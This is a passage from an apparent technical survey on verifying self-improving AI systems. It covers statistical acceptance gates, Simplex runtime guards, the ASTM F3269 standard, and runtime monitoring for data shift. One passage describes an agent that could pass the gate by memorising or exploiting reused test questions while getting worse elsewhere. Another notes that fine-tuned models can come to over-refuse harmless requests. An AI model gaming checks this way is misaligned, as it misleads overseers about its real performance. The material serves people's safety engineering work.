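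The experiments used small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, and another model edited their instructions. The gate used 40 school maths problems to decide which edits to keep, and 120 other problems showed whether the kept edits had actually helped. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. The greedy rule made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them didn't help. PACE made only the one good change, and it used about 18% fewer test problems because it stopped early.

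In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The greedy rule still made 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless, while PACE made fewer than one per run. Under the greedy rule, the smallest model lost about five points of accuracy. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a proper test rather than from being able to stop at any time.

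PACE limits the chance of error in each decision separately, so it doesn't solve the problem of the 12 worthless updates. If an agent proposes 100 worthless changes, PACE could accept about five of them. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and points to the low number of false acceptances in practice. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that the agent designs using earlier results from the same 40 problems.

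Statistical Gödel Machines, which replace the proofs of Schmidhuber's design with tests, control the error over the whole run. They have a fixed budget, for instance 5%, and give the k-th test an error rate of

5% / (k × (k + 1))

These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. But each test is harder to pass than the one before. The gambler's money must reach 40 for the first update to be accepted and 3,120 for the twelfth.

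Wu and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a stricter error rate lowers the chance of accepting a real improvement. For one fairly small improvement, a test with a 5% error rate had a 29% chance of accepting it. At the stricter rate allowed for the tenth test, the chance was under 5%, and even the best possible test with the same number of cases would have reached only 15%. They also prove that if there is a limit to how strong the evidence from each attempt can be, a gate with a fixed lifetime error budget will accept only a finite number of updates, so a system meant to learn for decades would eventually stop learning.

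The benefit of the stricter whole-run budget is also unclear. In a set of simulated runs, testing each update separately at 5% led to at least one false acceptance in 3% to 4% of runs, compared with about 0.2% for the whole-run budget. But almost all of the difference came from updates that had no effect, and the runs with the whole-run budget ended with worse performance. If a useless update does no harm, avoiding it isn't worth missing several good ones.

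One run with a real image classifier shows the gate working as intended. The first update raised accuracy by about 12 points on 25,000 random draws from a pool of confirmation images, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the confirmation test showed no improvement, so the gate rejected it. In a final check on other images, the second update was only 0.04 points better. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, compared with four hours for all the training, so a gate can add very little computing time when correct answers are plentiful.

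### TRUST and its error budget

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, which lies between these two approaches. TRUST limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, rather than trying to avoid every bad acceptance. An update counts as bad if its true score is at least a chosen margin below the current version's. In the main experiments, the margin was 10 points and the permitted share was 30%.

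The permitted share, 0.30, is the error budget for a run of 30 rounds. By default, each round spends an equal part of it, 0.01. The error rate for a round's test is

part of the budget spent × (number of updates accepted so far + 1)

and TRUST accepts the update if the gambler's money reaches 1 divided by this rate. In the first round, the money must reach 100. After four acceptances, it only has to reach 20. The gate can afford to relax because one bad update among five is a smaller share than one out of one. This avoids the ever-rising thresholds of Statistical Gödel Machines, at least while the agent keeps finding improvements.

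Before each test, a language model reads the history and can assign more of the budget to a promising update. A poor choice wastes budget, but the guarantee still holds because the model must choose before the test begins.

The researchers tested the gates on two question-answering tasks and a programming task with two language models, running each combination of task and model five times. The table shows the average results over the six combinations. An accepted update counts as an error here if it brought no improvement at all, which is stricter than the guarantee's definition.

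| Gate | Errors among accepted updates | Real improvements accepted | Final gain in points | Largest drop along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 | 5.0 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 | 0.05 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding test) | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein test) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

TRUST cut the errors from 45.59% to 2.78% and had the highest average gain. But the greedy rule finished only about one point behind, and ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy rule accepted many bad updates but recovered because new improvements kept arriving. TRUST's advantage is therefore mainly stability, which matters a lot to people who use the system every day and less to a developer who cares only about the final version.

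The two Statistical Gödel Machines accepted a total of three updates across all their runs. The Hoeffding test doesn't account for how rarely two versions disagree. The Bernstein test does, but it adds a safety margin that is large when there are few test questions. Wu and colleagues also describe an e-value version, which might have done better.

### What TRUST assumes about reused questions

TRUST draws its test questions from a fixed pool and returns them after each round. In these experiments, the pool had 200 questions for 30 rounds, so TRUST must have reused many of them. The agent also learns from earlier results. An update may therefore do well on these questions without being better in general, as in the simulation of the developer who exploited the same 100 cases.

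Gao and colleagues handle this with a correction called β, which raises the standard an update has to meet in proportion to the chance that the next question is reused. The guarantee then assumes that reuse doesn't inflate a bad update's result by more than β allows. With the chosen setting of 0.01, an update that is truly 10 points worse than the current version must look at least 8 points worse on the reused questions.

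The procedure doesn't check this. An agent that stored the answers to the 200 questions in its memory could score far better on them while getting worse at everything else. A memory that records past failures and their corrections might have the same effect without any deliberate cheating. The developer in the earlier simulation created a gap of at least 0.045 in AUC using only pass/fail results. That simulation used a different measure and a smaller test, but an agent that sees which questions it failed has much more information.

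The results on 300 separate questions suggest that overfitting was mild in these runs. They also show that the correction matters. In the one combination where the researchers varied it, errors among accepted updates fell from 23% with no correction to 10% at 0.01 and zero at 0.03, although the strictest setting reduced the final gain. The paper doesn't explain how to find the right value from data. Until someone does, the 30% limit is guaranteed only for makers who already know how much their agent overfits. It would be more dependable to reserve some fresh questions for each decision, or to tell the agent only whether it passed.

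### A gate that accepts nothing looks perfect

The last row of the table has no errors and no drops in performance, but a gate can always achieve this by rejecting everything. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, therefore argue that an audit of a gate should also count the opportunities it misses. They count a miss whenever an acceptable update was available in a round and the gate adopted none, so rejecting three good candidates in favour of a fourth good one doesn't count.

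Some gates reject every update because of the statistics they use. Suppose a robot's new version behaves exactly like the old one on its old tasks, and the gate must confirm that its success rate has dropped by no more than five percentage points on each. With Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible results, a gate making three comparisons needs 4,229 pairs of trials for each one. A test that counts how often the two versions' results differ needs only 117 pairs per comparison, because 117 pairs without a difference are already strong evidence that differences are rare. The robot has to perform every trial, so the choice of test can determine whether the gate accepts any updates.

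Ma and Wu tried both gates on a simple simulated robot that learned to push objects, with eight updates in each of 32 runs. With 2,000 trials per update, the gate that counted disagreements accepted 81 of the 256 updates. The Hoeffding gate accepted none, even with ten times as many trials.

Ma and Wu then let the gates' decisions affect what the robot learned next. The better gate missed 60% of its opportunities, and the robot ended with a success rate of 60%. A robot with no gate that included old examples in its training reached 100% and forgot nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning, without old examples or a gate, ended at 28%, slightly worse than never learning. In this simulation, including old examples in training protected old skills better than the gate did. But the tasks were unusually easy to keep apart, and Ma and Wu don't claim that the result would hold for real robots.

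Their paper also warns that under the Baseline policy, a skill could rise from a 30% success rate to 90%, then fall to 26%, and still be within five points of the original. They propose replacing the version used for comparison whenever a new one has proved at least as good, which requires no extra trials.

### Does the test predict what happens next?

All these guarantees apply only to the tasks in the test. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked how well such tests predict performance on new tasks. Its agents traded in simulated markets and wrote advice documents for themselves. At each update, the researchers noted which candidate did best on the agent's own tests, then tried all the candidates on episodes that had not been used in the choice.

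The two sets of results agreed only 56.9% of the time under an open rule, which accepted updates freely, and 55.8% of the time under a safeguarded rule, which required an improvement and no loss on earlier cases. The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. They made the agent safer mainly by reducing the number of updates accepted, and did not improve predictions of which updates would help.

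Accepting fewer updates was still worthwhile. Agents with safeguards forgot less and did better on new episodes, particularly those that differed most from what they had practised on. When most proposed changes are poor, a gate can be useful even if it is bad at telling good changes from poor ones. But a stricter error rate wouldn't have made the tests agree better with later performance, because even an e-value of 1,000, which is strong evidence about markets like those in the test, may be no evidence about next month's market.

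### Harms that the score doesn't measure

A gate also can't protect anything its score doesn't measure. When Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned a model on medicine, law and code, its safety score fell by more than half, yet a gate that measured only performance in those subjects could have accepted all three updates with strong statistical evidence. Wu and colleagues warn that no error budget can fix a badly chosen objective.

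A developer could add the missing requirements to the gate, for example that no update may lower the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests by more than a small margin, however much its other scores improve. This helps with harms that someone has thought of and can measure, but each added requirement takes more evidence to check. In Ma and Wu's example, checking ten old tasks at the eighth update takes 222 pairs of trials for each task instead of 117, even when nothing has changed.

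Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. An update might improve the program on nearly every scan but make it fail completely on one in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that such failures are rarer than that, the maker would need about 30,000 scans without a failure. At 5,000 scans a month, this would take six months, and the maker would have retrained the program six times by then. Staged release, which gives an update to a few users first, limits how many people such a failure can affect, but it doesn't reduce the number of scans needed to find it.

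## Can a fixed guard make up for an unverified learner?

An acceptance gate determines whether an update goes into use. A guard overrides any unsafe action while the updated system is running. Engineers verify the guard once, and the learner can then change any number of times, as long as the guard stays the same and can always override it. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, with the learner supplying the skill and the guard controlling which of its actions take effect.

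### A complex controller and a simple one

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, presented it as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system is running, so it was meant for updates from the start. It has three parts:

- a learning controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified
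- a backup controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify
- a switching rule, also verified, which gives control to one or the other

Engineers first work out the set R of all situations from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The switching rule allows the learner's next action only if every situation that could follow it is in R. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

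The safety proof is short. Suppose the system starts in R. If the rule allows the learner's action, the next situation is in R because the rule checks this before allowing the action. If the rule uses the backup, the next situation is in R because of how the engineers defined R. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chose its action, so it covers a well-trained network, an untrained one and every version in between.

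The backup has to be ready immediately. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the subject, describes designs in which the backup continuously calculates a safe response, even while the learner is in control.

### When should a car brake?

Suppose a car with a learned driving program is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The backup controller simply brakes, which slows the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. Once the brakes take hold, the car needs this distance to stop:

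20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

A guard that waited until the gap was 33.3 metres would brake too late, because it checks the gap only at intervals and the brakes take a moment to respond. Suppose up to half a second can pass between one check and the moment the brakes respond to an order given at the next. In the worst case, the learner accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for that half second. The car then covers 10.4 metres, reaches 21.5 metres per second, and needs another 38.5 metres to stop.

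The guard therefore leaves the learner in control only while the gap is more than 48.9 metres. At 10 metres per second, the same calculation gives 16.4 metres. If the guard took over only when the gap had shrunk to 33.3 metres at the higher speed, the car could hit the lorry at almost 14 metres per second.

Retraining the learner doesn't change any of these numbers, but worn tyres or a heavy load might. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second each second, and a guard that braked at 48.9 metres could let the car hit the lorry at 17.6 metres per second. A guard that always allowed for ice would need a gap of 126 metres and would brake constantly in ordinary traffic.

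### Blocking single actions

Simplex temporarily replaces the whole controller, while shielding leaves the learner in control and blocks or changes individual actions. To build a shield, engineers need a model of the environment that gives the possible results of each action. They use it to calculate which actions are safe in each situation.

Imagine a road divided into squares, with an obstacle ahead. The car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step, the learner can raise the speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and the car then moves that many squares. The engineers start with all situations in which the car hasn't crashed. They cross out any situation where every action leads to a crash or to a situation they have already crossed out, and repeat this until nothing changes:

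1. In the first round, they cross out speed 2 with no free squares ahead, and speed 3 with fewer than two. Even the slowest option causes a crash.
2. In the second round, they cross out speed 3 with two free squares. Slowing down uses both squares and leaves the car at speed 2 with none.
3. The third round finds nothing more to cross out.

An action is safe if it always leads to one of the remaining situations. At speed 2 with four free squares, for instance, speeding up would leave the car at speed 3 with one free square, so the shield blocks that action and the learner chooses between slowing down and keeping the same speed.

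This calculation is easy for a small grid, but the number of situations multiplies with each new variable. Ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ situations. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by blocking single actions when the problem is local and switching to the backup when it is more serious.

### Does the backup need its own proof?

The introduction to run-time assurance describes two schools of thought. One puts most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switching rule. The other makes no assumptions about the backup and checks its plans while the system runs.

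*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. The computer predicts where the learner's next action would lead and what the backup would do from there. If that whole path is safe, the computer stores it and allows the action. Otherwise, the system follows the last safe path it stored. The researchers used this method to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

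This is useful for a system that changes often, because its maker could retrain both the backup and the learner. Only the checking program and its model of the aircraft would have to stay fixed. A poor backup would make the system less useful, since the checker would reject more of the learner's actions, but the proof would still hold.

In the traditional design, the backup also stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the learner and retrains it while the system is in use. Its examples include a rover that drives around obstacles and a controller for an artificial pancreas.

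### Neural networks in an F-15

In early 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural networks could adjust their weights up to 80 times a second during flight. The networks were meant to keep the aircraft controllable after damage or a failure. They ran on a separate processor, while the flight-critical computer enforced limits and ran safety monitors (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

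*F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, describes one of these protections, a floating limiter. It kept each network's correction inside a window that could move only at a limited speed. If a correction pushed against the edge of the window too long, or went beyond a fixed outer range, the system disengaged the network. The limiter therefore combined the two methods, restricting small excesses and switching after large or persistent ones.

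For one test, the engineers froze the left stabilator, one of two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Moving the stick forwards or backwards then made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew it in formation with another aircraft, with and without the networks. The networks generally improved the pitch response and reduced the unwanted rolling, but they also introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft rocking from side to side.

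The safety system disengaged the networks only after very aggressive pilot inputs. It had no rule against the oscillation. That oscillation involved two learners, because the pilots were unconsciously compensating for the frozen surface while the networks adapted to the pilots. Limits on the networks' corrections could not guarantee that the aircraft would be easy to fly.

### A standard for aircraft

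Aviation has a standard for this kind of guard, F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM first published in 2017. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the approach run-time assurance and contrasts it with design-time assurance, the traditional practice of verifying each component before flight. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones, but parts of it may also apply to crewed aircraft.

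The standard uses its own names for the parts of Simplex and adds one that checks the incoming data:

| Part of the design | Name in the standard | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning controller | Complex function | Learned driving program |
| Switching rule | Safety monitor and switch | Check that the gap is over 48.9 metres |
| Backup controller | Recovery function | Braking |
| Check on incoming data | Input manager | Comparison of two distance sensors |

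The monitor must act at a threshold inside the permitted bounds, just as the car must brake well before it reaches the lorry. If the system crosses those bounds, the guard has failed. The monitor may return control to the learner once its behaviour is acceptable again. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper by people involved in the revision, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues warn that designers need to prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth.

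The guard has to meet the same level of assurance as the function it replaces or limits. If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, engineers must verify the guard to the most demanding level. They must also check that every condition in which the learner will operate is covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid the aircraft to operate in that condition. For example, a drone whose recovery function can't cope with strong wind must not use its learned autopilot in strong wind, even if the autopilot handles it well.

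ASTM says the standard also lets a maker upgrade the unverified function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. The standard's appendices include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts a drone's flight controls. But the standard describes an architecture and doesn't certify any aircraft. When ASTM published it, there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

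### A robot that learns as it walks

More recent experiments let physical robots learn as they operate. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second. They then had the real robot keep learning in 15-second runs while walking at 0.35 metres per second. The robot had to stay within 12 centimetres of its target height and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its intended direction, with further limits on its speed and turning.

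The guard combined the robot's measurements into a single number, V, which was 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the safe region. When V reached 0.65, a backup controller based on a physical model of the robot took over for ten control steps. With the guard, the robot stayed within its limits in the first run, before the learner had time to adapt, and in the 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th runs. Without it, the robot exceeded its limits both with the program trained in simulation and with a version that had continued learning for 20 runs.

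The 20 runs lasted only five minutes in total, so even if none had included a violation, they would not rule out a rate of one every two minutes. The case for the guard therefore relies mainly on the proof, which assumes that the physical model's errors change only gradually as the robot's state changes. The guard also requires the robot's computer to solve a set of equations in time for the next step, typically in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. The researchers had to use the less reliable of two versions of the solver on the robot because exchanging data with the more reliable one took too long.

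*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) criticises earlier designs for assuming that the backup is safe even when its model fits the real environment badly, for example in freezing rain. The paper's backup updates its physical model as conditions change. While in control, it must keep the robot inside the safe region, stay within the motors' limits and return the robot to a smaller inner region, where the learner takes over again. The space between the two regions allows for delays in computing, communication and the motors, much as the car's extra 15.6 metres do.

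### Turning the "if" of a proof into a guard

A guard can also be based on a proof about the learned network itself. Such a proof covers only a stated set of inputs, so the system can check whether each new input is in that set and respond safely when it isn't.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a method that first groups known inputs that are close together and have the same correct answer. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives this answer for every input in the surrounding region, including untested ones.

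They applied this to networks that advise a drone how to avoid other aircraft, using about 2.7 million known inputs. The verifier proved 177 regions safe, 125 of them against every wrong answer and 52 against particular wrong answers. Each input has five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, scaled to a common range. In one region, the network always answers "clear of conflict" for inputs within 0.28 of

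(0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33)

where the distance is the sum of the five differences. The input (0.25, 0.31, 0.28, 0.40, 0.33) has a distance of 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13, so the proof covers it. The input (0.35, 0.31, 0.28, 0.50, 0.33) has a distance of 0.33, so it doesn't. The guard therefore only has to calculate distances and compare them with the proved limits. If an input is outside every region, the network's answer may still be correct, but the guard has no proof of this and must choose a fail-safe action.

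The researchers' other example is a car that must stop at red lights. One proof shows that if the camera's network reports a red light, the braking system stops the car within three seconds. A second proof shows that the network correctly reports red for all images in certain regions. Together, the proofs show that the car stops for every red light whose image is in one of those regions. For all other images, the guard has to act, perhaps by slowing the car.

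After the camera's network is retrained, the first proof still holds but the second doesn't, because the regions apply only to the old weights. The guard would then be relying on an outdated list. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore suggest checking fixed components once and checking learning components at run time. The methods for reusing proofs could help update the list after each retraining. A Simplex guard doesn't have this problem, because its proof doesn't depend on the learner's weights.

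The hospital could use a simpler version of this guard. The program's 90% sensitivity applies only to the makes of scanner in the test. The program could read the make from each image file and send scans from any other make to a doctor without giving an answer. This would catch a new make of scanner on its first day, but not a change that the file doesn't record.

### What the guard has to know

A guard can enforce a requirement only if it can check it in time. The car can measure the gap ahead, but the hospital's program can't tell from a single scan whether it has missed a disease, because it would have to detect the disease to know. A sensitivity requirement also applies to an average over many patients, so no single answer can violate it. Zheng and colleagues note that some requirements engineers have verified in advance are still impossible to monitor, because they depend on future events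 or hidden physical conditions, or take too long to evaluate.

The guard also needs accurate information about its surroundings. If the software that detects objects misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on it will let the car drive on. This is a particular danger when the detector is itself learned, because retraining it changes the guard's inputs even if the guard's code stays the same. A separate radar would make the guard less dependent on the detector. The input manager in the ASTM standard helps by comparing independent measurements. It can detect, for example, a sensor that shows a constant gap while the car moves towards a stationary lorry.

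Finally, the guard needs a safe action to take. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a railway crossing, and an aeroplane in flight can't stop at all. Rueß (2022) observes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that current safety practice usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with today's autopilots. The ASTM standard likewise allows a person to act as the recovery function. This only works if the person is paying attention and has enough time to react. In the car example, the guard has half a second, so a driver who is reading a message can't replace automatic braking.

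A car that never moves would satisfy the guard, so the maker still needs an acceptance gate or another performance test to tell whether an update is worth having.

### Does it matter if the learner has forgotten?

Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield may hide catastrophic forgetting. After an update, the learner might constantly choose unsafe actions without anyone noticing, because the shield blocks them all. Instead of using a shield, their SafeAdapt method keeps the learner's weights inside a certified region.

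One reply is that people are affected by what the whole system does, not by what the learner would have done alone. If the guard works every time, a pedestrian is equally safe whether or not the learner can still brake on its own. Anisimov and colleagues themselves accept that shields can guarantee safety even after unrestricted updates.

But real guards sometimes fail, so safety also depends on how often the learner needs them. Suppose a car's guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the learner needs the guard once in 1,000 hours of driving, the guard fails about once in 10 million hours. If an update makes the learner need it every hour, the guard fails about once in 10,000 hours. The update has made the car 1,000 times more dangerous, although the guard is as reliable as before.

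The maker can deal with much of this by recording how often the guard intervenes. A sharp rise after an update would reveal the forgetting, and the maker could restore the previous version. The record wouldn't help if the learner had forgotten how to handle a situation that hasn't arisen since the update. Anisimov and colleagues' method checks every situation on its list, so it could find the problem earlier where such a list exists.

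The learner can also learn from the guard's actions. Whenever the walking robot's backup took over, the system replaced the learner's unsafe actions in the training data with the backup's safe ones. In the 20th run, the researchers turned the backup off, and the robot still walked safely. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) uses the same idea, storing the backup's recoveries as examples for the learner. In *Real-DRL*, the system trains on more of these examples as the robot gets closer to its limits, because dangerous situations are otherwise rare in the data.

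### Why conversations are hard to guard

For a general-purpose language model, even stating the requirement is difficult. Unlike "stay more than 48.9 metres from the lorry", the rule "don't help anyone cause serious harm" is not always clearly met or broken. The same explanation of a software flaw may help one reader fix it and another exploit it. A user can also divide a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions, so a guard that judges each answer separately could approve them all.

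Engineers also lack a good model of what happens after a system gives advice. They can calculate how far a car will travel in half a second, but they can't predict what a person will do with a paragraph of advice. They therefore can't work out which answers are safe the way they can work out which actions are safe for a car on a road divided into squares.

Refusing to answer as a fallback can do harm, for instance when someone asks what to do about an overdose. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier also showed that a model can become safer on harmful requests while refusing far more harmless ones. For an agent, stopping halfway through a task may be worse than finishing it. If it has deleted the old copy of a database but not yet written the new one, the safe action is to continue.

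A second model that judges the first one's answers may well reduce harm, but it is another large learned component that nobody has verified. It therefore lacks the main advantage of Simplex, which is that the part people have to trust is small and simple. The probe that still recognised harmful requests in 138 fine-tuned models is much simpler, but it reads the learner's internal state, so a later update could make it unreliable.

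Guards are more promising for the specific actions an agent takes. A short program can refuse any payment that would bring the day's total above $100, whatever the model has learned, written in its notes or read on a web page. The requirement is clear, the program can check it before the money leaves the account, and declining the payment is usually safe. But the program would still allow a $90 payment to the wrong person.

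## How can monitoring show that old evidence no longer holds?

Some failures, such as a small payment to the wrong person, become visible only after they happen. A guard can't block them, but a runtime monitor can report them to the maker.

A monitor can check whether the system has broken a requirement, such as whether the hospital program's sensitivity has dropped below 90%. It can also check whether the assumptions behind earlier evidence still hold, such as whether the scans still resemble those in the test. The two checks can give different results. A new scanner may produce such clear images that sensitivity rises, and a bad retraining can lower sensitivity while every scan looks normal. A broken assumption therefore means that the old evidence no longer applies, but not necessarily that the system has become worse. Checking assumptions is still useful because the hospital can notice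 a new kind of scan within days, while it may take months to learn that the program missed a patient.

### Checking a rule against the log

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues divide runtime verification into instrumentation, which records what the system does, and a monitor, which compares the record with the requirement and gives a verdict. The verdict can trigger an alert or a fallback.

Suppose the hospital requires a doctor to read every flagged scan within 24 hours. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "within" to ordinary logic:

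always (flagged → read within 24 hours)

The arrow means "if the first happens, the second must too". The monitor checks the rule by keeping a list of flagged scans that nobody has read, each with a deadline. Suppose the program flags scan A at 9:00 and scan B at 9:30, and a doctor reads B at 14:00. The monitor deletes B from the list and keeps A. At 9:00 the next morning, A's deadline passes and the monitor reports a violation. The monitor stores only the unread scans, so it can run for years without using much memory.

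The deadline is essential because no log, however long, can violate the rule "a doctor eventually reads every flagged scan". A doctor might still read the scan tomorrow. Rules about order don't need a deadline. If an agent must never delete a file before backing it up, the monitor only has to record which files have a backup, and it can report a violation as soon as the agent deletes a file without one.

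Retraining doesn't make these monitors out of date, because they don't depend on the learner's weights. But they do need a complete log. If the software fails to record that it flagged scan A, the monitor never sets a deadline for it. Agents need especially thorough logs, because a small error early in a task can lead to a harmful action many steps later. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording every stage of an agent's work in a form that reveals tampering.

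### Has the data changed?

No one can write a formal rule for what a diseased scan looks like, so monitoring the program's accuracy requires statistics. One approach is to look for distribution shift, which doesn't require diagnoses.

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, tested six detectors on image networks. Some use only the network's output, such as the score of its top answer. Another uses internal activations, the numbers that units inside the network produce. It treats a new image's activations as coordinates and measures their distance to those of the nearest training image. A large distance suggests that the training data contained nothing similar.

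No detector was best in every test. The distance-based detector scored 89% on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, but only 54% on pictures in an unfamiliar style, where guessing would score 50%. Makers therefore have to test a detector on the kinds of change they expect, and it may still miss others.

One strange scan is weak evidence of a change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence from many cases, using the kind of betting behind e-values. The monitor scores each case for strangeness, for example by the gap between the predicted result and the real one. It then pools the new case with a set of reference cases and calculates p, the share of the pool that is at least as strange as the new case. If only 3 of 100 cases in the pool are, p is 0.03.

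As long as nothing changes, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so an imaginary gambler whose money is multiplied by 1.5 − p after each case gains nothing on average. If strange cases become common, p is often small and the money grows. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches a set amount.

This simple version would also react to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition, from their age. If the hospital starts seeing more young adults, who were common in the training data and whose risk is easy to predict, an alarm would be unnecessary. WATCH therefore gives more weight to reference patients who resemble the new ones. It still raises an alarm if the patients are much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes sepsis more likely in children.

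A second monitor, which looks only at the inputs, helps to tell these two problems apart. It reacts to the older patients but not to the microbe, because the children's ages are the same as before. (Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the mathematical guarantee needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and they report that the experiments are unaffected.)

The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Moving the digits to a different position did the most harm, although a person would barely notice it. Some distortions that look worse did little harm.

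### From signs of change to an estimate of accuracy

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use the detector's output to estimate how accurate the network is now, without new labels. They first measure its accuracy on labelled examples of both familiar and changed images. If p is now the share of incoming images that have changed, then

accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on familiar images + p × accuracy on changed images

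The detector makes mistakes, so the share it flags is not the same as p. Suppose it flags 89% of changed images and, by mistake, 11% of familiar ones. If it flags 40% of the incoming images, then

p = (0.40 − 0.11) / (0.89 − 0.11) = 0.37

The network for wildlife photographs classified 91% of familiar images correctly but only 31% of changed ones. If 37% of the images are changed, its estimated accuracy is about 69%.

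The researchers tested the method on five image collections by replacing a chosen share of the familiar images with changed ones. The detector's score is the average of its success rates on changed and familiar images.

| Collection | Images | What changes | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, changed | Best detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT (wildlife) | 243,187 | Camera | 91% | 31% | 89% |
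| NICO++ | 230,000 | Setting, such as grass or water | 94% | 24% to 27% | 90% |
| OfficeHome | 15,500 | Style, such as clip art | 40% | 11% to 30% | 61% |
| Office31 | 4,110 | Type of camera | 39% | 5% | 89% |
| Polyps (growths in the bowel) | 1,323 | Hospital and equipment | 87% | 33% to 74% | 75% |

The estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. The method was usually no better than assuming the original test result still held when few images had changed, but its error was often at least ten times smaller than that assumption's when many had.

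The formula's main weakness is that it uses one accuracy figure for all changed images. The network was right 71% and 74% of the time on two of the unfamiliar polyp collections, but only 33% of the time on the third. A maker who had measured accuracy on the first two would greatly overestimate it on the third. The experiments also relied on images arriving in batches that were either entirely familiar or entirely changed. The errors were much larger with mixed batches.

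The researchers also estimated costs for the polyp case, using illustrative figures based on American prices. An examination costs $635, and missing a polyp adds $6,100. Having a doctor check the images costs about $1,925 per patient in total. Relying on the network alone therefore becomes more expensive than always using a doctor once its accuracy falls below about 79%. In the simulation, accuracy fell that far when about 40% of the images had changed. If the system called a doctor whenever the detector flagged a change, it stayed cheaper than always using one until about 90% had changed.

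### Has the error risen?

With labels, a monitor can measure the harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas start with labelled cases from before release and calculate an upper limit, U, on the original error rate. As new labels arrive, they calculate a lower limit, L, on the average error rate since release. The monitor raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

The tolerance is the increase in error that the maker will accept. L is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, however often the maker checks. The method requires no assumption about how the data change, and the labels can arrive late. The MAPIE software library includes this method.

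U would be too high a limit for the hospital. Its program missed 20 of 200 patients at release, and by the simple formula used for the earlier guarantees, its true miss rate could have been as high as 18.7%. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the miss rate would be 15%, still below U, so the alarm would probably never go off, however many patients the hospital waited for. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit in place of U, so the hospital could set the highest acceptable miss rate at 10%.

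An average since release also reacts slowly to a recent change. Suppose the program misses 10% of patients for a year and then 15%, and the hospital wants an alarm when the average exceeds 12%. Even if the hospital knew the miss rate exactly, the average wouldn't reach 12% until eight months after the change.

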